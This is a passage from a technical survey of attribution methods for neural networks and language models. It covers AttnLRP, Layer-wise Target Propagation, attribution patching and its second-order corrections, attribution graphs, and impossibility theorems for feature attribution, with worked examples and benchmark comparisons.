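xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

For example, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 0, the first score gets 2 · (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to no token, so AttnLRP is not strictly complete.

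*Revisiting LRP* describes another leak. Transformers represent word order with positional encodings, and existing LRP methods assign these no relevance.

Because the rule splits products equally, its scores can also depend on how the programmer wrote the model. For f = a²b at a = b = 1, the rule gives a and b 1/2 each if the program computes (a · a) · b. If it computes a · (a · b), a gets 3/4 and b gets 1/4. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that LRP and DeepLIFT lack implementation invariance, while SmoothGrad has it. Dependence on the implementation is a minor problem when comparing tokens within one model, but it complicates comparisons between architectures.

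### Running AttnLRP with ordinary backpropagation

Early AttnLRP software replaced the backward function of every layer. Arras and colleagues proved that this is unnecessary, because gradient × input already follows the LRP rule in dense layers, up to ε. Only the nonlinear steps need new code. The code relies on PyTorch's detach function, which returns a value unchanged but blocks any gradient from flowing back through it:

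```
normalisation:  y = x / detach(rms(x))
SiLU:           y = x * detach(silu(x) / x)
product:        y = 0.5 * a * b + detach(0.5 * a * b)
softmax:        unchanged
```

Here rms is the root mean square, which normalization layers in many language models divide by, and SiLU is a common activation function. None of these changes affects the model's output. After an ordinary backward pass, each token's gradient × input is its AttnLRP score.

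The line for products splits the relevance of y = ab equally between a and b. If the gradient arriving at y is d, the gradient for a is 0.5 · b · d, and multiplying it by a gives 0.5 · ab · d, which is half the relevance of y. The same calculation for b gives the other half.

This version is also faster than the explicit rules. On two types of GPU, Arras and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.8 to 2.0 times for BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times for Llama 3.2 1B. It needs no ε in the dense layers because it doesn't divide by their outputs. The only division that needs care is silu(x)/x, for which the code should return zero at x = 0.

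*How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?*, a page in the documentation of LXT, the main AttnLRP library, explains how to get the same result for SiLU with a custom PyTorch function. The sample code returns an undefined variable, so it needs a correction before it will run. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents software for architectures without ready-made rules. The software goes backward through the graph of operations that the differentiation library has already recorded and applies a relevance rule at each operation.

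### How well the methods work on transformers

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by replacing the highest-scoring tokens or image patches first, then repeating the process with the lowest-scoring first. A larger area between the two curves of the model's output means that the scores better separate important features from unimportant ones.

| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia |
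|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad, 20 copies | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad might have done better with more than 20 passes. On the vision transformer, most of AttnLRP's lead comes from an extra rule that gives more weight to positive contributions. When Achtibat and colleagues added this rule to LRP with constant attention weights, that method's result rose from 2.53 to 6.06. The Llama results are therefore better evidence for AttnLRP's new treatment of attention.

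Arras and colleagues used a grammar test instead. They gave models about 28,600 sentences in which another noun stands between the subject and the verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet are", and attributed the preference for the correct verb form to the input tokens. The subject should score high. On Llama 3.2 1B, the subject was among AttnLRP's top two tokens 88% of the time, compared with 69% for LRP with constant attention weights, 37% for gradient × input and 24% for random scores. On GPT-2 small, however, AttnLRP reached only 71%, compared with 74% for LRP with constant weights and 87% for ALTI-Logit, which splits up the logit with a second forward pass. On the older BERT base model, the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the ranking differs between model families, so a method that works on one family needs testing again on another.

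Tan and colleagues applied AttnLRP to mistakes that language models made on benchmarks of maths, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. For each mistake, they looked for an alternative to the token the model produced that would have put it back on a correct path, so that they could explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. They found a suitable pair of tokens for 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark. The attributions were informative for only some of these mistakes.

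### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-pass method for language models. A language model computes an output token's logit as the dot product of the model's last internal vector and a fixed vector for that token. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) carries this fixed vector backward through the layers, then scores each input token by taking the dot product of the resulting vector and that input token's embedding.

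LTP lets the user weight paths that carry content, such as the values in attention, differently from paths that control where content goes, such as queries and keys. By default, values get 1/2 and queries and keys get 1/4 each. AttnLRP's equal split produces the same shares, and LTP also uses AttnLRP's approach to softmax, so the two methods appear to give much the same scores when LTP is run with its default settings. Jantsch and colleagues didn't compare LTP with AttnLRP, so their results don't show whether LTP improves on it.

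They did compare LTP with older methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much of the correct token's probability survived when they kept only the top-scoring tokens, and subtracted what survived when they removed those tokens instead. Higher totals are better:

| Method | Facts | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
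| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

LTP's lead is largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. It didn't lead in every test on other models. Average attention weights did better on film reviews with Llama 2 7B (31.9 against 26.3), and DePass, which splits up the forward pass, did better on facts with Qwen3 4B (20.5 against 15.8).

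Varying the weights tests the equal split. In a separate run on film reviews, the default weights scored 38.3. Sending everything in attention through the values, which treats the attention weights as constants, lowered the score to 28.4. Sending everything through the queries and keys lowered it to 6.8. Both paths evidently carry information about which words mattered, though the best balance varied with the task.

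LTP took 129 seconds on the set of questions about paragraphs, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching, which reruns the model for each component it tests. On the shorter facts, LTP took 5 seconds and activation patching took 15. The advantage on long texts comes from the single backward pass, so other single-pass methods should share it. LTP's scores don't add up to the logit. On a normalised scale, the average gap was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient × input.

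### Which method to use

Integrated gradients is a good default for image classifiers and tabular data if there is a sensible baseline and enough compute for 100 or more passes. Running it with two different baselines shows how much the conclusions depend on the baseline. DeepLIFT is a substitute that takes less compute, for networks that don't multiply activations together. Expected gradients suits comparisons with a group rather than a single case. Checking completeness helps catch numerical errors, but completeness alone isn't a reason to trust a method, since researchers have proved that complete methods can mislead.

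For recent language models, AttnLRP is the strongest single-pass candidate in these tests, and it is easy to try because it needs only a few extra lines of code. Integrated gradients is a useful check because it doesn't depend on special rules for each layer. The table shows the number of passes for one output, where *m* is the number of steps or samples.

| Method | Forward + backward passes | Choices to make | Question it answers |
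|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 + 1 | None | Which features would change the output most if they changed slightly? |
| Gradient × input | 1 + 1 | None, but zero acts as the baseline | How much would each feature contribute if the model were linear? |
| Integrated gradients | (m + 1) + m | Baseline, number of steps | Which features account for the difference from the baseline's output? |
| Expected gradients | m + m | Background data, number of samples | Which features account for the difference from the group's average output? |
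| SmoothGrad | m + m | Amount of noise, number of copies | Which features is the output sensitive to, on average, near this input? |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 + 1 | None | Which features activate units that raise the output? |
| Grad-CAM | 1 + part of 1 | Layer | Which regions contain patterns that raise the class score? |
| DeepLIFT | 2 + 1 | Baseline | Roughly which features account for the difference from the baseline's output? |
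| LRP | 1 + 1 | Rule for each type of layer | How does the output divide up if each unit passes back shares in proportion to contributions? |
| AttnLRP | 1 + 1 | Extra rule for vision transformers | Which tokens supplied the content behind the output or directed attention to it? |
| LTP | 1 + 1 | Weights for content and control paths | The same as AttnLRP, with an adjustable balance between the two roles |

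## Scoring the internal components of language models

The backward pass computes a derivative for every value inside the model on its way back to the input, so the same calculation can score the model's *components*. These are usually attention heads or *neurons* (single entries of the vectors inside the dense layers). Researchers use these scores to find the *circuit* behind a behaviour, meaning a small set of components and connections that produces it.

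Component scores are also the clearest way to measure how wrong gradient-based estimates can be. We can define a component's correct score as the result of a particular experiment, then run it and compare the result with the estimate, whereas people can reasonably disagree about the correct score for a word or a pixel.

### Activation patching

The experiment is *activation patching*, which replaces one component's value with its value from another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which should continue with "Jessica". Their contrast prompt has "Ashley" in place of the second "Michael", so nothing singles out Jessica any more. To test one attention head, we:

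1. run the contrast prompt and save the head's output,
2. run the original prompt and record the log-probability of "Jessica",
3. run the original prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and let the later layers respond to the change.

If the log-probability is −0.5 in the second step and −1.7 in the third, the head's effect is −1.2, so the head evidently carried information about who gave the drink. A different contrast prompt tests for different information. If the only difference between the two prompts were "bar" versus "shop", the same head might have no effect.

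The first two runs can be reused for every component, but the third has to be repeated for each one. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, which is manageable for a few prompts. There are far more neurons, especially if each token position is counted separately. Kramár and colleagues put the total at 2.7 billion for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Even at 1,000 runs a second, patching them all would take a month, and researchers usually want averages over many prompts.

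### Estimating every patch from one gradient

*Attribution patching*, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the results of all these experiments from one gradient. Let a be a component's value on the original prompt, a + δ its value on the contrast prompt, and M the chosen output as a function of that value. The exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces M(a + δ) with M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ. The M(a) terms cancel, and the estimate is

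Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Suppose a head's output is (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the contrast prompt, so δ = (−1.5, 0.5). If the gradient is (0.6, −0.2), the estimate is −0.9 − 0.1 = −1.0, compared with the measured −1.2. Apart from its sign, this estimate is gradient × input with the contrast prompt as the baseline.

```
x = run(original)                     # forward pass, keep every a
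y = run(contrast)                     # forward pass, keep every a + δ
g = grad(log_prob(x, "Jessica"), x)   # backward pass
for each component c:
    score[c] = sum_over_entries(g[c] * (y[c] - x[c]))
```

Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore score every component, whether there are 144 or 2.7 billion.

The method can also score connections between components. An edge from head A to head B carries A's output into B's input, and patching it changes only what B receives from A. The estimated effect is the change in A's output multiplied by the gradient at B's input, and one backward pass computes all the gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every edge this way and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scored GPT-2's 32,491 edges over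 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on a single L40S GPU.

Syed and colleagues compared their circuits with ones that researchers had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, their method did better than ACDC, an earlier method that patches edges one at a time and removes those that make little difference. But on a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates of individual effects explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. Apparently, a rough ranking can be enough to recover most of a known circuit. The hand-made circuits are imperfect, though, so agreement with them is limited evidence.

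Syed and colleagues also point out that the choice of output can make every score zero. ACDC's recommended metric was the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. It is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum for the unpatched model, and its gradient there is zero. A logit difference or a log-probability avoids this problem.

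### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large effects that attribution patching had scored near zero. These false negatives are more serious than false positives because patching a high-scoring component reveals whether its score was wrong, while nobody patches a component that looks useless.

Saturated attention is one cause of error in the linear estimate. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 6 and 0, so the first gets a weight of 0.998. If the contrast prompt lowers the first score to −2, the weight drops to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at a score of 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the linear estimate is 0.0025 · (−8) = −0.02, about 1/45 of the true change. AtP*, an improved method, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, then uses the gradient only to estimate how the new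 weights affect the output. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is that a component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the component's estimate is 1.00, so its average is no longer close to zero.

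In tests on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters, the attention fix caught most of the important queries and keys that had been missed. The extra backward passes caught a few important neurons, but they made less difference when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt.

### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang work out the size of the error by adding one more term to the expansion:

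Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the entries of a. The middle term measures how much the gradient changes between a and a + δ, and it accounts for most of the error when δ is small. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes.

If M = a³ and a patch changes a from 1 to 2, the exact effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient at a = 1 is 3, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 3 × 1 = 3. The second derivative there is 6, so the second-order term adds ½ × 6 × 1² = 3. This raises the estimate to 6 and leaves a remainder of 1.

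The correction needs only the product of the Hessian H with δ, so the software doesn't compute the full Hessian, which would take one backward pass for each entry of δ. Instead, it computes the gradient g while recording the operations of the backward pass, takes the dot product of g with δ, and runs a second backward pass from the result. This gives Hδ, and its dot product with δ is δᵀHδ. On Pythia-410M, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

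Most of the error in a neuron's score evidently comes from how later layers respond to the patch, rather than from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the final output was between 2 and 66 times as large as the activation function's curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). When they used the activation function's curvature as the correction, the error rose above 750%. AtP*'s attention fix still approximates the response of later layers with a straight line.

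The same quantities give a *reliability score*:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

This is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. In the example, it is 3/3 = 1, and the actual error is 4/3 of the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had estimates off by that much.

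In the attention example, the score is about 4, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, but the corrected estimate is still only −0.10, when the true value is −0.88. The result can be worse with a ReLU, because the gradient and the second derivative are both zero on its flat side, so neither the score nor the correction shows that a larger change would matter.

When one step isn't enough, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K smaller steps and correct each one, which shrinks the remainder in proportion to 1/K². For M = a³ and two steps, the estimates of 2.25 and 4.5 add up to 6.75, so the remainder falls from 1 to 0.25.

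### How much the correction helps

The main test used the five heads with the largest exact effects. The table shows the average error on these heads as a percentage of the range of exact effects. For comparison, it also includes ten-step integrated gradients along each head's own path.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
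| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

On the name task, the five-step correction removed more than 80% of the error for GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia-410M, a one-step correction more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for the quadratic approximation, which made the correction overshoot.

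The factual tasks barely improved. With enough steps, integrated gradients along a head's own path should converge to the exact effect, but on Gemma the error leveled off at almost the same value as with the five-step correction. On Pythia's name task, the error was still 18.47% with 35 steps. Because both refinements stalled at about the same error, smaller steps probably won't help, and the remaining error may come from how the experiment set up the patches or the gradients. Zhang and Wang don't identify a cause.

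These errors can distort a ranking, as they did for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2. This head detects repeated words, which matters here because the repeated name is the wrong answer. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold.

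The error also depends on where in the network we measure. Across factual prompts on Pythia-410M, the median error was about 4% for attention heads and 45% for the *residual stream*, the running total that passes from layer to layer. For neurons, it was 35% before the activation function and 4% after it. Patching a neuron has the same effect before or after the activation function, so it makes sense to take the gradient after it, where the error is smaller.

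### When patching takes less work than correcting

Computing integrated gradients for every head of Llama 3.1 8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate this at about 25 GPU-days per task and use that figure to argue for their correction. But patching all 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, roughly a twentieth of the computation, and the result is exact.

For a single head, the correction takes one forward and two backward passes, while patching the head takes one forward pass. The correction saves computation only if one calculation corrects many components, and Zhang and Wang describe extracting all the corrections from one joint product. However, each component's share of that product also includes its interactions with the others. For example, suppose M = ab with a = b = 1, and the patch adds 1 to each. Attribution patching gives the exact effect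 of patching a alone, which is 2 · 1 − 1 = 1. The joint product would add ½ to that estimate because b changes too.

Zhang and Wang also recommend correcting only the flagged components, which on GPT-2 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them with 28% of the computation. The 28% figure appears to leave out the reliability score, which needs the same Hessian product as the correction. Once the score has been computed, the one-step correction takes essentially no extra computation, so a high score is better used to choose which components to patch.

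### Learning from a few exact measurements

Measuring a component's effect exactly also shows how far off its estimate was. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use these errors to improve the estimates for components they haven't patched.

On a single prompt, the estimates for many neurons are wrong in the same direction. The method patches a small sample of neurons, some with high estimates and some with low ones, and adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.50, it adds 0.03, which the −0.50 outlier doesn't affect. It uses its remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

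With 256 measurements per layer on Gemma 2 9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same running time was used only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead. Both uses of the running time found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain is in the accuracy of the many smaller scores.

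The other version works across prompts. The estimate for each head tends to be wrong in a similar way throughout a task, so the method measures this error on some prompts and uses it to correct the head's average estimated effect on the rest. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any patching on the new prompts. The initial measurements take time, and where the correction helped, the method needed a projected 500 to 2,700 prompts to save time overall.

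The correction can also increase error, as it did on the name task with Qwen2.5 7B, where the error of the averages rose by 52%. The method had measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large, and errors on those prompts may not be typical. Testing the correction on measured prompts left out of the fit would show whether it helps before anyone relies on it.

### Which accuracy matters

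Two other methods change the backward pass, as relevance rules do for input tokens. RelP, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, multiplies δ by coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by the gradient. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass through softmax and normalisation. In softmax, when attention to one token falls, attention to the others rises. If the tokens carry the same information, the output hardly changes, so the gradient gives all of them low scores. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects this compensation.

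Zhang and Wang found that GIM had a larger error than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. For GPT-2 on the name task, the error on the top five heads was 54.71% for GIM and 18.07% for attribution patching. But actually patching one component also triggers the compensation, so a method that removes the compensation should disagree with single patches. GIM is meant to find circuits, and two components that can replace each other may both belong in a circuit. The result also depends on how single-component error is measured. In their smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, the error across attention heads was 2.6% for GIM and 4.4% for attribution patching.

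Circuit measures can also rank methods differently. The MIB benchmark has one score for how much of a model's performance a circuit recovers and another for how closely its behaviour matches the full model's. On the name task with Gemma 2 2B, averaging gradients between the two prompts was best on recovered performance (3.29, against 1.28 for plain edge attribution), while plain edge attribution was best on matching behaviour (0.045 against 0.054, where lower is better). The five-step correction beat both methods on both scores in five of the six settings Zhang and Wang tested, but not in this one.

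The right test depends on the claim. If the claim is that a particular head matters, researchers should compare its score with the effect of patching that head. Showing that 20 heads are enough to produce a behaviour requires replacing everything else and running those 20 together, since accurate scores for individual heads don't guarantee that they are sufficient as a group.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

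A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its score hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that re-expresses a layer's values as thousands of *sparse features*, only a few of which are active at once. These features are patterns inside the model, such as one that represents the end of a subordinate clause, rather than features of the input.

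Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used gradient-based attribution to study how a small Pythia model handles ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", which could continue with a comma or with "was". They estimated the effect of switching off each sparse feature using a version of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, because plain attribution patching is often inaccurate. They found 65 important features for this type of sentence, many of them related to grammar. They then measured how much of the model's preference those features reproduced on their own, with 1 meaning a full match. The score was 3.48 for this type of sentence and 0.20 for another. The features they found may all be relevant, but they clearly missed others that matter.

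*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) presents *attribution graphs*, which show how sparse features influence one another on a single prompt. Anthropic replaces the model's dense layers with *transcoders*, networks that imitate those layers using sparse features, and fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt. This makes the path from one feature to another's input linear, so multiplying the gradient by the first feature's activation gives its exact direct contribution. One backward pass from a feature computes the direct contributions of everything that feeds into it. The graph can mislead where the transcoders imitate the model badly. It also doesn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another, because the attention weights are fixed.

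### Mistakes on realistic benchmarks

Activation patching requires a matching contrast prompt, which is easy to write for a sentence about Michael and Jessica but hard for an agent's 12,000-token transcript. In their April 2026 study of benchmark mistakes, Tan and colleagues avoided this by contrasting two output tokens instead of two prompts. They also built graphs without transcoders. To find what feeds into a token's vector at some layer, they took the dot product of that vector with its stored gradient, ran their modified backward pass from this product to an earlier layer, and multiplied the result by the values at that layer.

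A heat map over the input was enough to explain most of the analysed mistakes in instruction following, coding and agent tasks. The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. For example, when a user asked for a travel plan without commas, Qwen3-0.6B used a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the prompt hardly reduced the model's preference for writing a comma, but it clearly did so in the larger Qwen3-4B.

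The graphs did not explain many of the maths mistakes. In one, the model had to continue 1.0175²⁰ ≈ 1.4 and chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The graph showed which tokens the model used but not how it carried out the calculation. Finding that out might require tracing individual neurons.

People judged whether a map explained a mistake. At first, two annotators agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of a set of coding cases. A more objective check was to mask the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred its wrong answer. Across 60 mistakes, this took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. The high-scoring tokens therefore included words that the mistakes depended on, but moving the model away from one wrong token doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

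Tan and colleagues also found that in larger models, the instructions counted more strongly against the wrong token. They see this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. However, part of the shift follows from how the scores are defined. They roughly add up to the wrong token's lead over the correct one, so the total has to fall when a larger model prefers the correct token. The share of that fall that comes from the instruction, rather than from the rest of the text, is more informative.

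### Screen, flag, verify

Gradients can also screen components, and patching can then test the highest-scoring ones directly, with an extra step to flag doubtful scores. Averaging absolute scores over prompts, as Syed and colleagues did, keeps positive and negative effects from canceling. Scores for queries and keys need the attention fix from AtP*.

We should flag components with a high reliability score and those whose rank changes a lot between the plain and corrected estimates. Then we patch the components with the highest estimates, followed by the flagged ones. On GPT-2's name task, patching the 30 heads with the highest estimates would have caught the head that attribution patching ranked 27th, and it would have taken 30 patched runs instead of 144.

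The last step is to check for important components among those that scored low. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of these low-scoring components and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component the screening missed. If that limit is close to the effects already found, more components need patching.

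## What may be inferred from an attribution

People usually read an attribution to learn something that the scores don't measure directly. They may conclude that raising a high-scoring feature would raise the output, that a feature with a score of zero has no effect on the output, or that the model used the bright part of an image because the evidence was there. Functions with one or two features are enough to show how each conclusion can be wrong.

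### One score, two directions

Integrated gradients can give a feature the same score for two functions that respond in opposite directions to a small change in it. Suppose f = x and g = 4x − 3x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The slope of f is always 1, and the slope of g, 4 − 6x, averages 1 between 0 and 1, so x gets a score of 1 for both functions. But at x = 1 the slope of g is −2, so raising x a little raises f and lowers g. Any other complete method has the same problem, because with a single feature the score has to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

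In both cases, the plain gradient gives the right direction only for small changes. Moving from x = 0.5 to x = 1 lowers g by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1, although extrapolating from the slope of +1 at x = 0.5 gives an increase of 0.5. The output rises to a peak of 1.33 at x = 2/3, then falls back to 1.25 at x = 5/6 and is lower than that for any larger x.

A score of zero is no safer to interpret, because the input may still affect the output. At x = 4/3, g is 0, the same as at the baseline, so integrated gradients gives x a score of 0 although the slope there is −4. At the peak the gradient is 0, but moving x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 2021 analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

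Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, argue that much of this confusion comes from treating a height as a slope. A Shapley value measures how far a feature has lifted the output above its average, so it can be zero at one input even if the output depends heavily on the feature elsewhere. They therefore conclude that a model uses a feature if the feature's score varies across many inputs. For g, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of the score is 0.13, so the model uses x. Comparing scores at several inputs also distinguishes f from g. At x = 0.5, for example, the score is 0.5 for f and 1.25 for g.

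### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the failure to distinguish f from g is general among attribution methods that are both complete and *linear*, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. If there are several baselines, completeness refers to the model's average output over them.

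The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over a wider range than the one the user is asking about, and some of the baseline values lie in the outer part of that wider range. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition whenever the behaviour near the input is also piecewise linear.

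Now suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near an input, such as rising or falling, and decides by applying some rule to the scores. For each behaviour, take the model on which the rule is least likely to be right. The theorem states that these two probabilities add up to at most 1, or, in the language of statistical tests,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule answers "rising" 70% of the time when it sees a score of 1, it is right 70% of the time about f and 30% of the time about g, which adds up to 1. Tossing a coin achieves the same total.

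The proof constructs models that behave alike near the input but get different scores, or that behave differently there but get the same score. Suppose h(x) = 3 − 2x for x between 0.9 and 1.1, so h is falling there and h(1) = 1. To the left of 0.9, let h follow a straight line to some value at the baseline, x = 0. The score is 1 if h(0) = 0 and −5 if h(0) = 6. By choosing h(0), we can produce any score without changing h near the input. With more features, linearity allows the same construction one feature at a time. Since any score can go with any local behaviour, we cannot infer that behaviour from the score alone.

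The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For any differentiable model, the gradient predicts the effect of a small enough step well, but it doesn't show how small the step must be. AttnLRP isn't strictly complete either, but that is no evidence that it is better for answering such questions.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, using the functions axⁿ − x with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, an input of 1, and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 with equal probability, the slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.36a − 1. These have opposite signs when *a* lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. The paper reports that the signs disagree at least 25% of the time in general, but its calculation relies on the baselines averaging zero, a condition missing from the stated result. With a single baseline of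 0.9, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. How often the score has the wrong sign evidently depends a lot on how far the baseline is from the input.

### Tests on eight datasets

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained 10 networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network. Average accuracies ranged from 80% to 100% on the seven classification tasks.

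The researchers tested the scores on two tasks. The first was to decide whether raising a feature raised the output on average. The second was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example with that one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They tried 40 thresholds for turning each score into an answer and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms.

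SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but not all. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

The results on tabular data are more worrying than those on images, because people use SHAP to advise loan applicants on what to change. The image tests scored single pixels, 10 per example. Changing one pixel by a tenth of its range hardly affects a classifier, and few users would ask about it, so these tests are weak evidence of whether a map highlights the right region. Both tasks also concern small changes around the input, which favours methods that use only the model's local behaviour.

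### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs it concerns. For g at x = 0.5, running the model at 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives 1.32, 1.28 and 1, which shows both the rise and the fall.

They also worked out how many runs it takes to detect that a model depends on a feature, if the output can change by at most *L* per unit of the feature. Suppose the output differs by ε somewhere within a distance δ of the input. Then it must also differ, by less, over a stretch of width 2ε/L around that point, and a random query lands in the stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ). The chance that at least one of *n* queries finds it is

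1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an output change of 1% and a feature change of up to 5%, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so the chance that at least one of five queries succeeds is 92%. If the largest difference is at the edge of the range, half of the interval where a query would succeed falls outside the range, and we need about twice as many queries.

Testing ten features jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, is much harder because a query has to be close in all ten at once. The probability of that is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 runs. In the worst corner of the range, the probability falls to 0.2¹⁰, and the search would take more than 20 million runs. Random search is therefore practical for one feature or a few. For a larger group, it makes more sense to choose the change that matters, such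 as deleting the whole watermark, and measure its effect.

### Trained models and the worst case

One objection to the theorem is that training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their proof doesn't show whether structure from the data or the training procedure helps attribution methods in practice.

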